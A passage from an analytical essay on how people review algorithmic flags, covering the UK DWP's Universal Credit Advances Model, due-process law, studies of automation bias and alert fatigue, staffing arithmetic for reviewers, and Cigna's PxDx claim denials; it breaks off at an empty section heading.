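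The day after the hearing, someone asked the department for the document that told staff about the change. The department produced its guidance on suspensions, which didn't mention a change, and the Information Commissioner's Office found no evidence of any further record (*Decision notice*, 2024). The ask-first policy depends on short queues and apparently has no written rule behind it, so it could easily lapse when the queues grow.

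The department has since adopted the ask-first approach for a new kind of flag. It can now require banks to identify accounts whose owners may have too much in savings or have spent too long abroad. According to DWP's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*, such a flag only shows where officials may need to enquire further and does not indicate fraud.

### What the Advances Model has returned

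The department has published enough about the Advances Model for outsiders to roughly estimate *B*. In a letter to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, the department's most senior official reported that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). Over that time, caseworkers had refused about 7,000 of the requests it flagged, so the average benefit of a true flag was about £700 at most.

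Part of *C* is public too. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department's fairness assessment, found a median delay of one day for flagged requests that a caseworker then approved. Requests that no fraud check had picked out went through the same day. If a day's wait did £50 of harm to someone with no money for food, a flag would need about a 7% chance of being right to justify the delay.

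The median doesn't show how long the longest waits were, and it leaves out honest applicants whose requests caseworkers refused. They can apply again, and the refusal doesn't automatically end their Universal Credit claim. But the department counts every refusal as a correct flag, so a wrongful refusal makes the model appear to perform better.

Nobody can tell from the published figures whether the model reaches 7%. The department calls it 2.9 times as effective as random selection, meaning that the share of requests caseworkers refuse is 2.9 times as high among high-risk requests as in a random sample. (The sample combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions", which presumably means that the same fraction of each group was sampled, because a half-and-half mix couldn't produce a ratio above two.) The PPV would be about 3% if 1% of all requests were fraudulent, and about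 15% if 5% were. Schofield told the committee that the department has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure the true share.

The cost of the model isn't public either. *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that when journalists asked whether the model had saved more than it cost, the department didn't say. One member of the committee that questioned Couling put the department's spending on machine learning at £70 million, but that presumably covers other tools. The BBC reported a forecast that better targeting of investigations could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31, which makes £5 million in three years look very small.

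In the department's defence, refusals don't measure the full benefit, because a check may also deter fraudsters from applying. In 2020 the National Audit Office reported around 100,000 fraudulent advances in 18 months, worth £100 million to £150 million. The department's estimate for 2024–25 was between nothing and £60 million. Schofield credits the department's controls as a whole for the improvement, and the model was only one of them. The estimate for 2021–22, the year before the model went live, was £20 million to £85 million, which overlaps too much with the 2024–25 range to isolate the model's effect.

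The harm also falls unevenly. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis in February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, though the department saw "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment". The 2025 assessment compares, across groups, how often the model flagged requests and how often caseworkers then refused them.

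| Group | Comparison group | Relative chance of a flag | Relative chance that the flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Applicants aged 55 to 65 received at least 2.8 times as many false alarms per head as those aged 35 to 44, and flags on the older group were much weaker evidence. In its assessment, the DWP admits that the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups and promises to retrain it, but concludes that concerns about discrimination were minimal.

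Non-UK nationals received more than twice as many false alarms per head as UK nationals, even though flags on the two groups were about equally reliable. The IMA, the watchdog for European citizens' rights in Britain, accepted the department's assurances that nationality is not a risk factor in the model (IMA, 2026). Leaving nationality out doesn't rule out a disparity, because other details of a claim can be correlated with it. The department couldn't test for disparities by race, sex or disability as the law defines it, because too few flagged applicants had answered its equality questions.

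These figures may not be the latest, because the Public Accounts Committee has since published the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), which covers a newer assessment of the model's effectiveness.

### A hearing before the money stops

Long before machine learning, American courts had to decide whether officials could suspend benefits before hearing from the recipient. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), people on welfare in New York City challenged a procedure that ended their benefits first and offered a full hearing afterwards. The US Supreme Court ruled that the hearing had to come first. The city had to explain why it meant to stop the payments, let recipients answer in person and question the witnesses against them, and have someone impartial decide the case on the evidence. The Court accepted that this meant paying some ineligible people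 for longer, because it thought that less serious than leaving an eligible person with nothing to live on during the dispute.

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) showed that some benefits could stop without a prior hearing. Officials had ended George Eldridge's disability benefit after reviewing a questionnaire and medical reports. He could reply in writing beforehand, but could have a hearing only afterwards. The Court found this sufficient after weighing three factors:

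- the private interest at stake;
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much further safeguards would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Disability benefits didn't depend on poverty, so the Court expected that losing them would usually do less damage than losing welfare. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture. The majority judged the procedure by typical cases. The break-even formula has the same weakness when it uses an average harm, because the average can be far too low for a particular household.

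Neither case binds a British agency, but any deployer can use the three factors. At the imaginary agency, the private interest is a poor household's money for rent and food. Suspending payments on the flag alone would cut off 9,800 entitled households to stop 1,600 wrong claims, and a letter that gave reasons and invited a reply would probably prevent most of the wrongful suspensions. The government would pay the 1,600 wrong claims for two more weeks, at a cost of £320,000, some of which it may recover. That is about £33 for each entitled household that would otherwise go without £200 for two weeks. The agency must check the claims in either case, so it should write to households before it suspends their payments.

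A different flag could justify suspending payment at once and offering a prompt hearing. Suppose fifty claims name the same bank account, and the agency has found 95% of such claims fraudulent in the past. The risk of a mistake is then small, and the agency may never recover money paid to a gang.

A right to reply may do little good if the system is badly designed. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) describes MiDAS, a data-matching system that accused more than 40,000 people in Michigan of unemployment insurance fraud in two years without any human involvement. An audit found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. The wording of the system's notices led people to admit fraud without meaning to. Gilman argues that individual hearings can't correct errors on this scale, and that they are almost useless when claimants can't find out how the system works.

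As a safeguard, the DWP hides the flag from caseworkers so that it won't sway them, but a caseworker who doesn't know that the model picked a request can't tell the applicant.

### Whether hardship and savings fit on one scale

The formula and the *Mathews* factors both weigh a claimant's hardship against public money. One might object that these shouldn't be weighed on one scale, because an eviction is more than a financial loss and the Treasury's savings don't help the evicted family. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw made a related complaint in 1976, that the Court's calculation in *Mathews* left out people's dignity. The problem is milder on a hospital ward, where the patient who risks getting an unneeded drug may also benefit from early treatment.

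Any threshold implicitly weighs stopping wrong claims against cutting off entitled households. An agency that suspends payments on flags with a positive predictive value (PPV) of 14% is acting as though stopping one wrong claim were worth cutting off six entitled households. The agency may never have considered that ratio, and may have set the threshold to suit the size of its staff, but the households still lose their money. Calculating the ratio lets ministers, courts and claimants dispute it. Preventing fraud also benefits other claimants, since money lost to fraud can't pay for their benefits.

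An agency also doesn't need an exact exchange rate to choose well. In the example above, asking is better than suspending at a PPV of 14% unless a wrongful suspension does less than about £73 of harm. Few people would value the harm of two weeks without income that low, even if they disagreed about whether it was £300 or £3,000.

This doesn't answer someone who believes that no saving entitles the state to take rent money from a person who has done nothing wrong, because a threshold shows the trade an agency is making but doesn't justify it. Someone with that belief could still use the formula within a fixed limit, much as *Goldberg* requires a hearing before an agency stops welfare payments but lets the agency weigh costs when it decides whose claims to question.

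## How reviewers err when the system is wrong or the queue is long

Whatever threshold a deployer chooses, the system will flag some cases wrongly and miss others that deserve a flag. An agency that writes to a household before suspending its payments, or a hospital that sends a nurse before giving antibiotics, is relying on a person to notice a false flag. Researchers test how often people notice errors by giving them wrong advice and recording what they do.

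### Physicians with flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI has since superseded. Half the physicians saw the recommendations as the model wrote them, and the other half saw them after the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. Three doctors who did not know which recommendations each physician had seen then graded the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

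The physicians with flawed advice averaged 73.3%, and the others averaged 84.9%. The statistically adjusted difference in the preprint was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). On the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 76.1% and 90.5%. A reasonable alternative earned half marks, according to the copy of the trial's registration on MedPath, a clinical trials database, so these scores are not exactly the percentages of correct diagnoses.

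The averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the six recommendations contained no planted error in either group. If the two groups did equally well on those three cases, the difference between them on the other three would have been about 28 points. Participants could also choose whether to read the advice, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% did, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been even larger.

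But the control group received correct AI advice rather than no AI advice, so the 14 points combine the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. If unaided physicians would have scored 75%, the flawed advice did almost no harm and the correct advice added ten points. If they would have scored 85%, the correct advice added nothing and the flawed advice did all the damage. The trial can't show which case is closer to the truth, which a hospital would need to know when deciding whether to introduce such a tool.

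The trial is relevant to deployers who rely on human review because a good part of the planted error got past the physicians, even though they had training, could ignore the advice and had more than twelve minutes per case.

### Whether it matters that a machine gave the advice

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have objected that wrong information from any source misleads people. A physician might do just as badly after a wrong suggestion from a senior colleague or a textbook, in which case "automation bias" would be a misleading name for the effect in the Pakistan trial. The trial can't rule this out, because no participant received the same errors attributed to a different source.

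Gaube, Suresh and colleagues had already made that comparison in *Do as AI say* (2021). They gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the physicians' diagnoses less accurate under either label. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI. So the objection is probably right about the psychology, at least for advice that a physician reads and then accepts or rejects.

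The objection covers only commission errors. Omission errors happen when people take a system's silence to mean that all is well, and few colleagues watch every patient on a ward around the clock. The objection also offers deployers little reassurance, because a colleague who misreads one X-ray gets one diagnosis wrong, while a faulty model can give the same wrong advice about every similar patient in every hospital that uses it. If reviewers all tend to accept that advice, their mistakes won't cancel out.

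The objection does matter for the choice of remedy. If people go wrong because they absorb bad information, teaching them about the particular failings of AI may not help much. That would fit the results of the Pakistani trial, but the trial had no untrained group, so nobody can say how much the 20-hour course achieved.

### What explanations do

For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists, with nearly 14 years' experience on average, to diagnose 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step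 reasoning. The researchers left the model's mistakes in the advice.

| Format of the advice | Model's first choice correct | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often radiologists gave the model's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

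The gains from the first two formats could have been due to chance, so only the step-by-step reasoning clearly helped. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning enabled radiologists to identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures give this little support. Radiologists repeated a wrong diagnosis about as often when they could read the reasoning as when they saw little more than the diagnosis. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, so this group had better advice. Among only the cases where the model did equally well in every format, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage, though that comparison leaves out some of the cases where advice could make the most difference.

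The ranked list had the worst results. Doctors use such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early, yet radiologists who received one often gave the model's wrong first choice. A list of five may give the impression that someone has already searched for alternatives. But on a difficult scan, a radiologist might have made the same mistake without the model. The model also failed on different cases in different formats, and some of those cases may have been harder than others.

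Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions, some with explanations of the AI's advice and some without. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. When the advice came with an explanation, the students acted as though the AI were 15.2 points more accurate than it was. The researchers attribute this to the fluency of modern systems, whose explanations are equally persuasive whether the recommendation is right or wrong.

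The AI was right in 73% of cases, so the average effect of explanations was

$$0.73 \times 6.3 - 0.27 \times 4.9 \approx 3.3 \text{ points}$$

Most hospitals would turn the explanations on for an overall gain of 3.3 points, although patients whose cases the AI got wrong would be worse off. At the same rates, explanations do more harm than good once the AI is right less than 44% of the time, and most of the flags in the earlier sections are right far less often than that. The result may not carry over from diagnoses to alerts, or from students to experienced clinicians, but a deployer shouldn't assume that attaching reasons to each flag will help reviewers spot the false ones.

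When people see the advice may also matter. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research in which people deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before thinking about the case themselves. The effect was particularly strong among physicians who saw the AI's explanation first. A nurse answering a sepsis alert always sees the system's output first, and so does a caseworker opening a flagged claim, unless the agency hides the flag.

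### Errors that people can and can't see

Diagnosis is difficult even without misleading advice. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task that anyone could check with a little patience. The researchers recruited 2,784 online workers in the United States to read greenhouse gas emissions from tables in company reports. For each of ten tables, the workers saw a figure that the researchers had written but presented as an AI's, and had to say whether it was correct. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, in which four of the figures were wrong.

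How often people caught a mistake depended on its type. They caught 82% of the simple slips, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of the figures from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. But they caught only 31% of the figures that broke the rules about what to count, even though the rules were on every screen. One figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and only 21% of people judged it correctly. Nobody read the tables without suggestions, so it is unclear how many of these errors came from deferring to the suggestions and how many from the difficulty of the task.

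Some false flags on benefit claims are obvious, and others are subtle. A caseworker can see at a glance that a flag has confused two people with similar names. She needs to know the rules and ask the right questions to see that a flag is false because two people at one address are lodger and landlord. Human review is therefore likely to remove the obvious false alarms and leave many of the subtle ones.

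Beck and colleagues also varied three features of the task at random. Some workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, which made disagreeing more work than agreeing, and they rejected fewer figures. The study's abstract presents this as people accepting wrong suggestions to save effort, and they did miss more errors. But they also rejected fewer figures that were right, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though this difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. The extra work made people more likely to agree with the AI, and whether that is harmful depends on what the AI has proposed. If a caseworker must write a justification to clear a flag but can confirm it with one click, the errors will fall on claimants.

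The other two features made no difference. Workers did equally well whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong, so early failures didn't make them more careful. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers didn't help, but it was only 75 pence and most people had no chance of getting it.

Attitudes to AI seemed to matter more. Just under half the workers had filled in a survey a week earlier, and those with a favourable view of AI missed more of its errors. Sceptics were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers couldn't assign scepticism at random, so the sceptics may simply have been more careful.

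### Why experience may not correct a reviewer

Reviewers might learn a system's weaknesses by working with it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to an experimental drug and the other half as much less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, and physicians could have learned this from the recovery rates.

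In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they were labelled as sensitive. The 105 physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled as sensitive and 56% of the others. They later rated its effectiveness on a scale of 0 to 100, averaging 70 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50.

In the second experiment, the drug was useless, because 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians gave it to 78% of the patients labelled as sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero.

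Because of their own decisions, the physicians missed much of the evidence. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients fare without the drug. A fraud team that investigates only flagged claims has the same problem, so it needs an audit sample that includes unflagged claims.

The experiments have weaknesses. As Vinas and colleagues acknowledge, following the label is a sensible way to start when the disease is unfamiliar and there is no other information. The experiments also had no group without labels. In the second experiment, physicians believed the useless drug worked even for patients whom the AI had labelled as less sensitive, so some of the mistake did not come from the AI. People commonly credit a treatment when most patients would have recovered anyway. The gap between the two groups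 of patients, about 20 points in each experiment, is a better measure of the label's own contribution.

Attitudes to AI didn't predict how the physicians treated patients, unlike in Beck and colleagues' study. The two results may not conflict, since sceptical emissions workers could look up the right answer in the table at once, whereas physicians who doubted the labels could confirm their doubts only by withholding the drug from patients who might need it.

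### Experts doing their own work

Nobody in these experiments could hurt a real patient or claimant. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, suspect that such low stakes explain much of the automation bias found in research. Nine of the studies they reviewed found automation bias and four didn't. Five of the nine recruited people from Amazon Turk, a site that pays small sums for online tasks, and asked them about matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two recruited people with relevant knowledge, such as medical students, but gave them tasks unlike their normal work. In the last three, experts did realistic tasks, and the evidence of bias was much weaker. (These groups add up to ten studies rather than nine, so the counts are not exact.) All four studies that found no automation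 bias also had experts doing realistic tasks.

The explanation is plausible because someone paid by the task earns more by agreeing quickly, while a doctor has to consider a patient and a medical licence. It would also account for Vinas and colleagues' results without implying much about how physicians behave at work, because no physician has experience of an invented disease.

But Ziadeh and Knoche counted studies without combining their results, so a small study that failed to detect an effect weighs as much as a large one that found it. The Pakistani physicians were doing something close to their job, and the errors still misled them. Most of the studies that found bias also asked people to predict something uncertain, which Ziadeh and Knoche think makes people rely on AI more. Predicting who will develop sepsis is that kind of task, so clinical experience may protect a nurse less than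 it would in a task where she can check the answer.

Reviews of medical research suggest that automation bias has a moderate effect on experts. According to Rosbach and colleagues, one review found that clinicians abandoned a correct judgement for a system's wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. Another found that wrong advice made an incorrect clinical decision 26% more likely.

### Ten seconds per image

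Rosbach and colleagues also studied people doing routine work, but added time pressure. Their 28 participants were pathology staff, nearly all of them qualified pathologists and most with over 15 years' experience. They estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Pathologists usually do this by eye, and the estimate affects treatment because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells can miss a mutation. The researchers used 25%, the minimum for one common form of DNA sequencing, as the threshold for separating correct from incorrect judgements.

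Each participant worked alone to make an estimate for each of 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's predictions. The predictions came from a real AI that was very accurate on about half the images and well off on many of the others. In each round, participants had only ten seconds per image for half the images.

| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error working alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
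| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Correct judgements reversed after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those reversals | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Average reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

On average, participants who had the AI and a ten-second limit were more accurate than participants who worked alone with no time limit. A laboratory with a backlog could reasonably see this as a reason to buy the tool.

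Participants' estimates became closer to the truth overall, but when they crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI, they were more often wrong to do so. They crossed to the AI's side in 67 of the 560 assessments made with it, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a correct judgement in the other 38.

Rosbach and colleagues report a 7% rate of automation bias, based on 38 harmful switches in 560 assessments. That rate could understate or overstate the AI's influence. A harmful switch was possible only when the AI was wrong and the participant had first been right. Many of the 560 assessments don't meet those conditions, so the rate must be higher among those that do. But a pathologist who estimates the same image twice won't give exactly the same figure, so some participants would have switched from right to wrong in the second round without any AI.

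There were 19 harmful switches with the time limit and 19 without it, although Rosbach and colleagues had expected time pressure to make them more common. The errors in those cases were larger under time pressure, which the researchers interpret as more severe automation bias. But they offer the difference only as a description of their data, and with so few cases and such widely scattered errors, it could easily be due to chance.

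The change in reliance is better established. The measure is the share of the distance between a person's own estimate and the AI's that the person moved. If *I* is the initial estimate, *A* the AI's prediction and *w* the reliance, the final estimate is

$$F = (1 - w)\,I + w\,A$$

Someone who thinks that 20% of the cells are tumour cells, and sees the AI predict 40%, will settle on 29.6% if her reliance is 0.48 and on 30.8% if it is 0.54. The two answers barely differ, but both are on the wrong side of the 25% line if her first estimate was right. She could cross that line without trusting the AI's estimate over her own, just by compromising between the two. People who make yes-or-no decisions can't compromise like this, which may be one reason findings about pressure vary so much between tasks.

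Participants with over 15 years in the field relied on the AI about 0.18 less than those with under five, on a scale where the average was about 0.5. The AI made participants more confident, and the more confident they felt when using it, the more they relied on it. If a supervisor asks reviewers whether they are sure of their decisions, the reviewers who sound surest could therefore be the ones who checked least.

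The ten-second limit was also artificial. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists normally feel rushed by the number of cases waiting rather than by a time limit on each one. A person with a long queue can choose how to divide her time, and may skip some checks to do others properly. The experiment doesn't show how reviewers perform in the sixth hour of a shift, or when a manager is asking about the backlog.

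### Alert fatigue

Clinicians might ignore alerts because they have too much to do, or because they have learned that most alerts aren't useful. Ancker and colleagues (2017) tried to separate these causes in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, using records from 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during a visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. Their workload had no detectable effect, and their response to a newly introduced alert didn't decline over time.

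This suggests that uninformative alerts do more damage than a heavy workload, but it doesn't prove that the clinicians were wrong to ignore them. Patients with several illnesses get more reminders, some of which may not suit them, and clinicians have often responded well to a repeated reminder the first time it appeared.

Dismissing an alert is usually correct. In the hour-by-hour count from Boston, only about 4% of alerts were right, so a nurse who closed every one unread would make the correct decision about 24 times out of 25. She could stop reading them for this reason alone, without any lapse of attention. But she would then miss the patients who do have sepsis, because their alerts look like the false ones.

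### When the target is rare

Even reviewers who look at every case miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured it in a hospital's breast screening service. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the radiologists' ordinary work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, and missed 12%.

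The images were the same and the readers were experts doing their own job, so Ziadeh and Knoche's criticism of online workers doesn't apply. When a target is rare, people seem to demand stronger evidence before they report it and give up searching sooner. Both habits make sense if nearly every case is normal. Evans and colleagues think the effect is usually adaptive, but it is dangerous in a screening service.

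The effect could distort an audit sample. The imaginary benefit agency from the earlier sections has 400 wrong claims among 88,600 unflagged ones, fewer than one in 200. If its auditors missed 30% of the wrong claims in their sample, the agency would estimate that its system had overlooked 280 wrong claims instead of 400, and would put the system's sensitivity at 85% when it was 80%. The 30% is only an illustration, because checking a claim is different from searching an image, but an auditor who has passed 200 sound claims in a row will probably read the next one less closely than the first.

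How often an AI is wrong could also affect how well people catch its mistakes. Mistakes were common in the experiments above: the Pakistani physicians got bad advice on half their cases, the emissions workers on four of the seven scored tables, and Khanna and colleagues' students on 27% of decisions. A reviewer whose system is wrong once in a hundred cases has far less reason to expect an error, so she may catch a smaller share of its mistakes than the people in these experiments did, even if fewer get past her in total because the system makes fewer. No experiment described here tested this directly, but the possibility is a reason to be careful with the more reassuring results on experts.

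### Trusting the silence and doubting the flags

At the imaginary agency, the same staff can ignore the system's flags and defer to it when it raises none. Only 14% of its flags are right, so a reviewer who distrusts them will usually be correct. Of the claims it leaves unflagged, 99.5% are sound, so a reviewer who never checks those will almost always be correct too. Both habits come from the low base rate, and together they leave nobody looking for the unsound claims, whether or not the system flagged them.

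This accounts for ignored flags and unnoticed omissions, but not for reviewers who accept false flags. Whether they accept one seems to depend on how hard it is to check and how much trouble it takes to disagree. In Beck and colleagues' study, workers caught most of the mistakes they could see in the table but missed most of those that required applying a rule, and they disagreed less when disagreeing meant more typing. A caseworker could dismiss an obviously mistaken name match in seconds and, on the next claim, accept a risk score she has no way to question. A savings target or the fear of blame for a late diagnosis also gives reviewers a reason to accept.

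Reviewers also differ from one another. Suppose one caseworker confirms 80% of the flags she receives and a colleague confirms 20% of similar ones. A claimant's outcome then depends heavily on who opens the file. Their manager can't see this from the team's overall rate of 50%, and might take that rate as a sign that the team is exercising judgement. The overall rate also can't show whether either caseworker is confirming the right flags.

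The AI's threshold for making suggestions influences which habit people pick up. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024), 78 professional annotators marked up videos in three equal groups. One group worked without AI, the second reviewed suggestions from a "restrained" AI, and the third reviewed suggestions from a "zealous" AI, which missed less but made more false suggestions. Neither of the groups with AI knew which kind it had. The annotators with the zealous AI worked faster and missed less, presumably because deleting a false suggestion is easier than noticing something nobody has pointed out. When everyone then worked without AI, those who had used the restrained version did worse, as though they had got out of the habit of searching.

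The video result may not justify a low alert threshold on a ward. An annotator can delete a false suggestion in a moment, but a nurse has to walk to a bedside, and the video task had nothing like a night when only one alert in 25 is right. A low threshold works when reviewers can dismiss false flags quickly and still have time for the rest. If the queue is long and each check is slow, they would probably learn to stop reading the alerts.

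## Staffing and designing the review

A deployer can work out before launch whether its reviewers will have time to check the flags. Suppose the imaginary benefit agency screens 100,000 claims a month, which produces 11,400 flags. Its 20 reviewers each have 120 hours a month to check them. That is 2,400 hours in total, or less than 13 minutes per flag.

### How many reviewers the flags need

A caseworker may be able to dismiss an obvious mistake in 13 minutes, but a subtle one may require reading the file, telephoning the claimant and looking up the rules. If that takes 40 minutes, the agency needs 7,600 hours a month, or about 64 reviewers. Even then, it would have no spare reviewers for a month with more flags than usual.

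If the agency keeps 20 reviewers and requires 40 minutes per check, the reviewers will finish 3,600 flags a month and leave 7,800 unchecked. After three months, 23,400 flags will be waiting, and a claimant at the back of the queue will wait another six and a half months. If payments continue during the wait, the agency merely catches fewer wrong claims. But if flags stop payments, thousands of entitled households will go without money because of how the agency staffed the review.

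Splitting the review into two stages would help. Suppose a five-minute first look clears half the false flags and wrongly clears 5% of the true ones. Reviewers would then spend 40 minutes on each of the remaining 6,420, and the agency would need 44 people. The agency could also raise the threshold until only 3,600 flags arrive, which its current staff could handle, but the system would then miss more wrong claims. A better system would help most. With a specificity of 97% and the same sensitivity, it would produce 4,540 flags, which 26 reviewers could check.

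Reviewers who are short of time may not use it well. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they concentrated on borderline marks, or on mistakes they had learned to expect from the AI. The study consisted of only four small workshops, held to find out what people wanted from an interface, so the results don't show which approach catches the most errors. But an agency that can't fully check every case should probably decide which cases to check fully, instead of leaving that choice to each reviewer.

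Even a well-staffed review lets errors through. Suppose reviewers clear 70% of the false flags and uphold 95% of the true ones. The agency then takes 4,460 adverse actions, 2,940 of them against people who are entitled to their money. Reviewers are about three times as likely to uphold a true flag as a false one, so a reviewer's approval roughly triples the odds that a flag is right. The share of correct flags rises from 14% to 34%, which is still far too low to justify stopping anyone's payments.

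| False flags that reviewers clear | Wrongful actions per month | Share of all adverse actions that are wrongful |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,900 | 76% |
| 70% | 2,940 | 66% |
| 90% | 980 | 39% |
| 98% | 196 | 11% |

The table assumes that reviewers uphold 95% of true flags throughout. In practice, reviewers who clear more false flags would probably clear more true ones too.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

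The human part of a review can become very small, as it did at the American health insurer Cigna. Its rule-based PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system compares the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis and flags claims where the pair isn't on an approved list. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had used the system to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files.

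At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent five minutes on each, they would have needed 25,000 hours. At the imaginary agency's pace, that is about 100 people working on nothing else for the two months.

Cheap review cut the cost of a denial to almost nothing, which also made small claims worth denying. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small bills. When Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. It estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so appeals could correct few of the mistakes.

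Cigna disputes much of this. Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software that matches codes and speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap procedures, and said it was not artificial intelligence or an algorithm. According to *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, from Becker's, the company said it sends mismatched claims to physicians in groups of no more than 50, and that each claim is reviewed individually. The review happens after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from getting care. Cigna also says that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, and that doctors and hospitals in its network should not bill patients for the rest.

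The 94% figure shows that PxDx mostly pays claims, but it doesn't measure how carefully doctors examined the other 6%. The 1.2-second average doesn't show how many denials were wrong either, because a longer look would change nothing if the approved list were always right. But in a case ProPublica described, a denial letter with a doctor's signature told a patient that his $350 blood test was not medically necessary. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his records and found that he had needed it.

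Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse it of using PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". At the end of March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits to the six named plaintiffs but let them try again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that he also accepted that three of them lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition survived. Cigna's own requirements called for a human doctor to evaluate whether care was needed, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances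 case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025).

In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August records that one plaintiff dropped out, leaving two. Later that month the parties proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask to represent other Cigna members as a class. The trial date is 30 November 2027, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and a similar case is under way in Connecticut. No trial has yet tested whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

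### Deciding before seeing the advice

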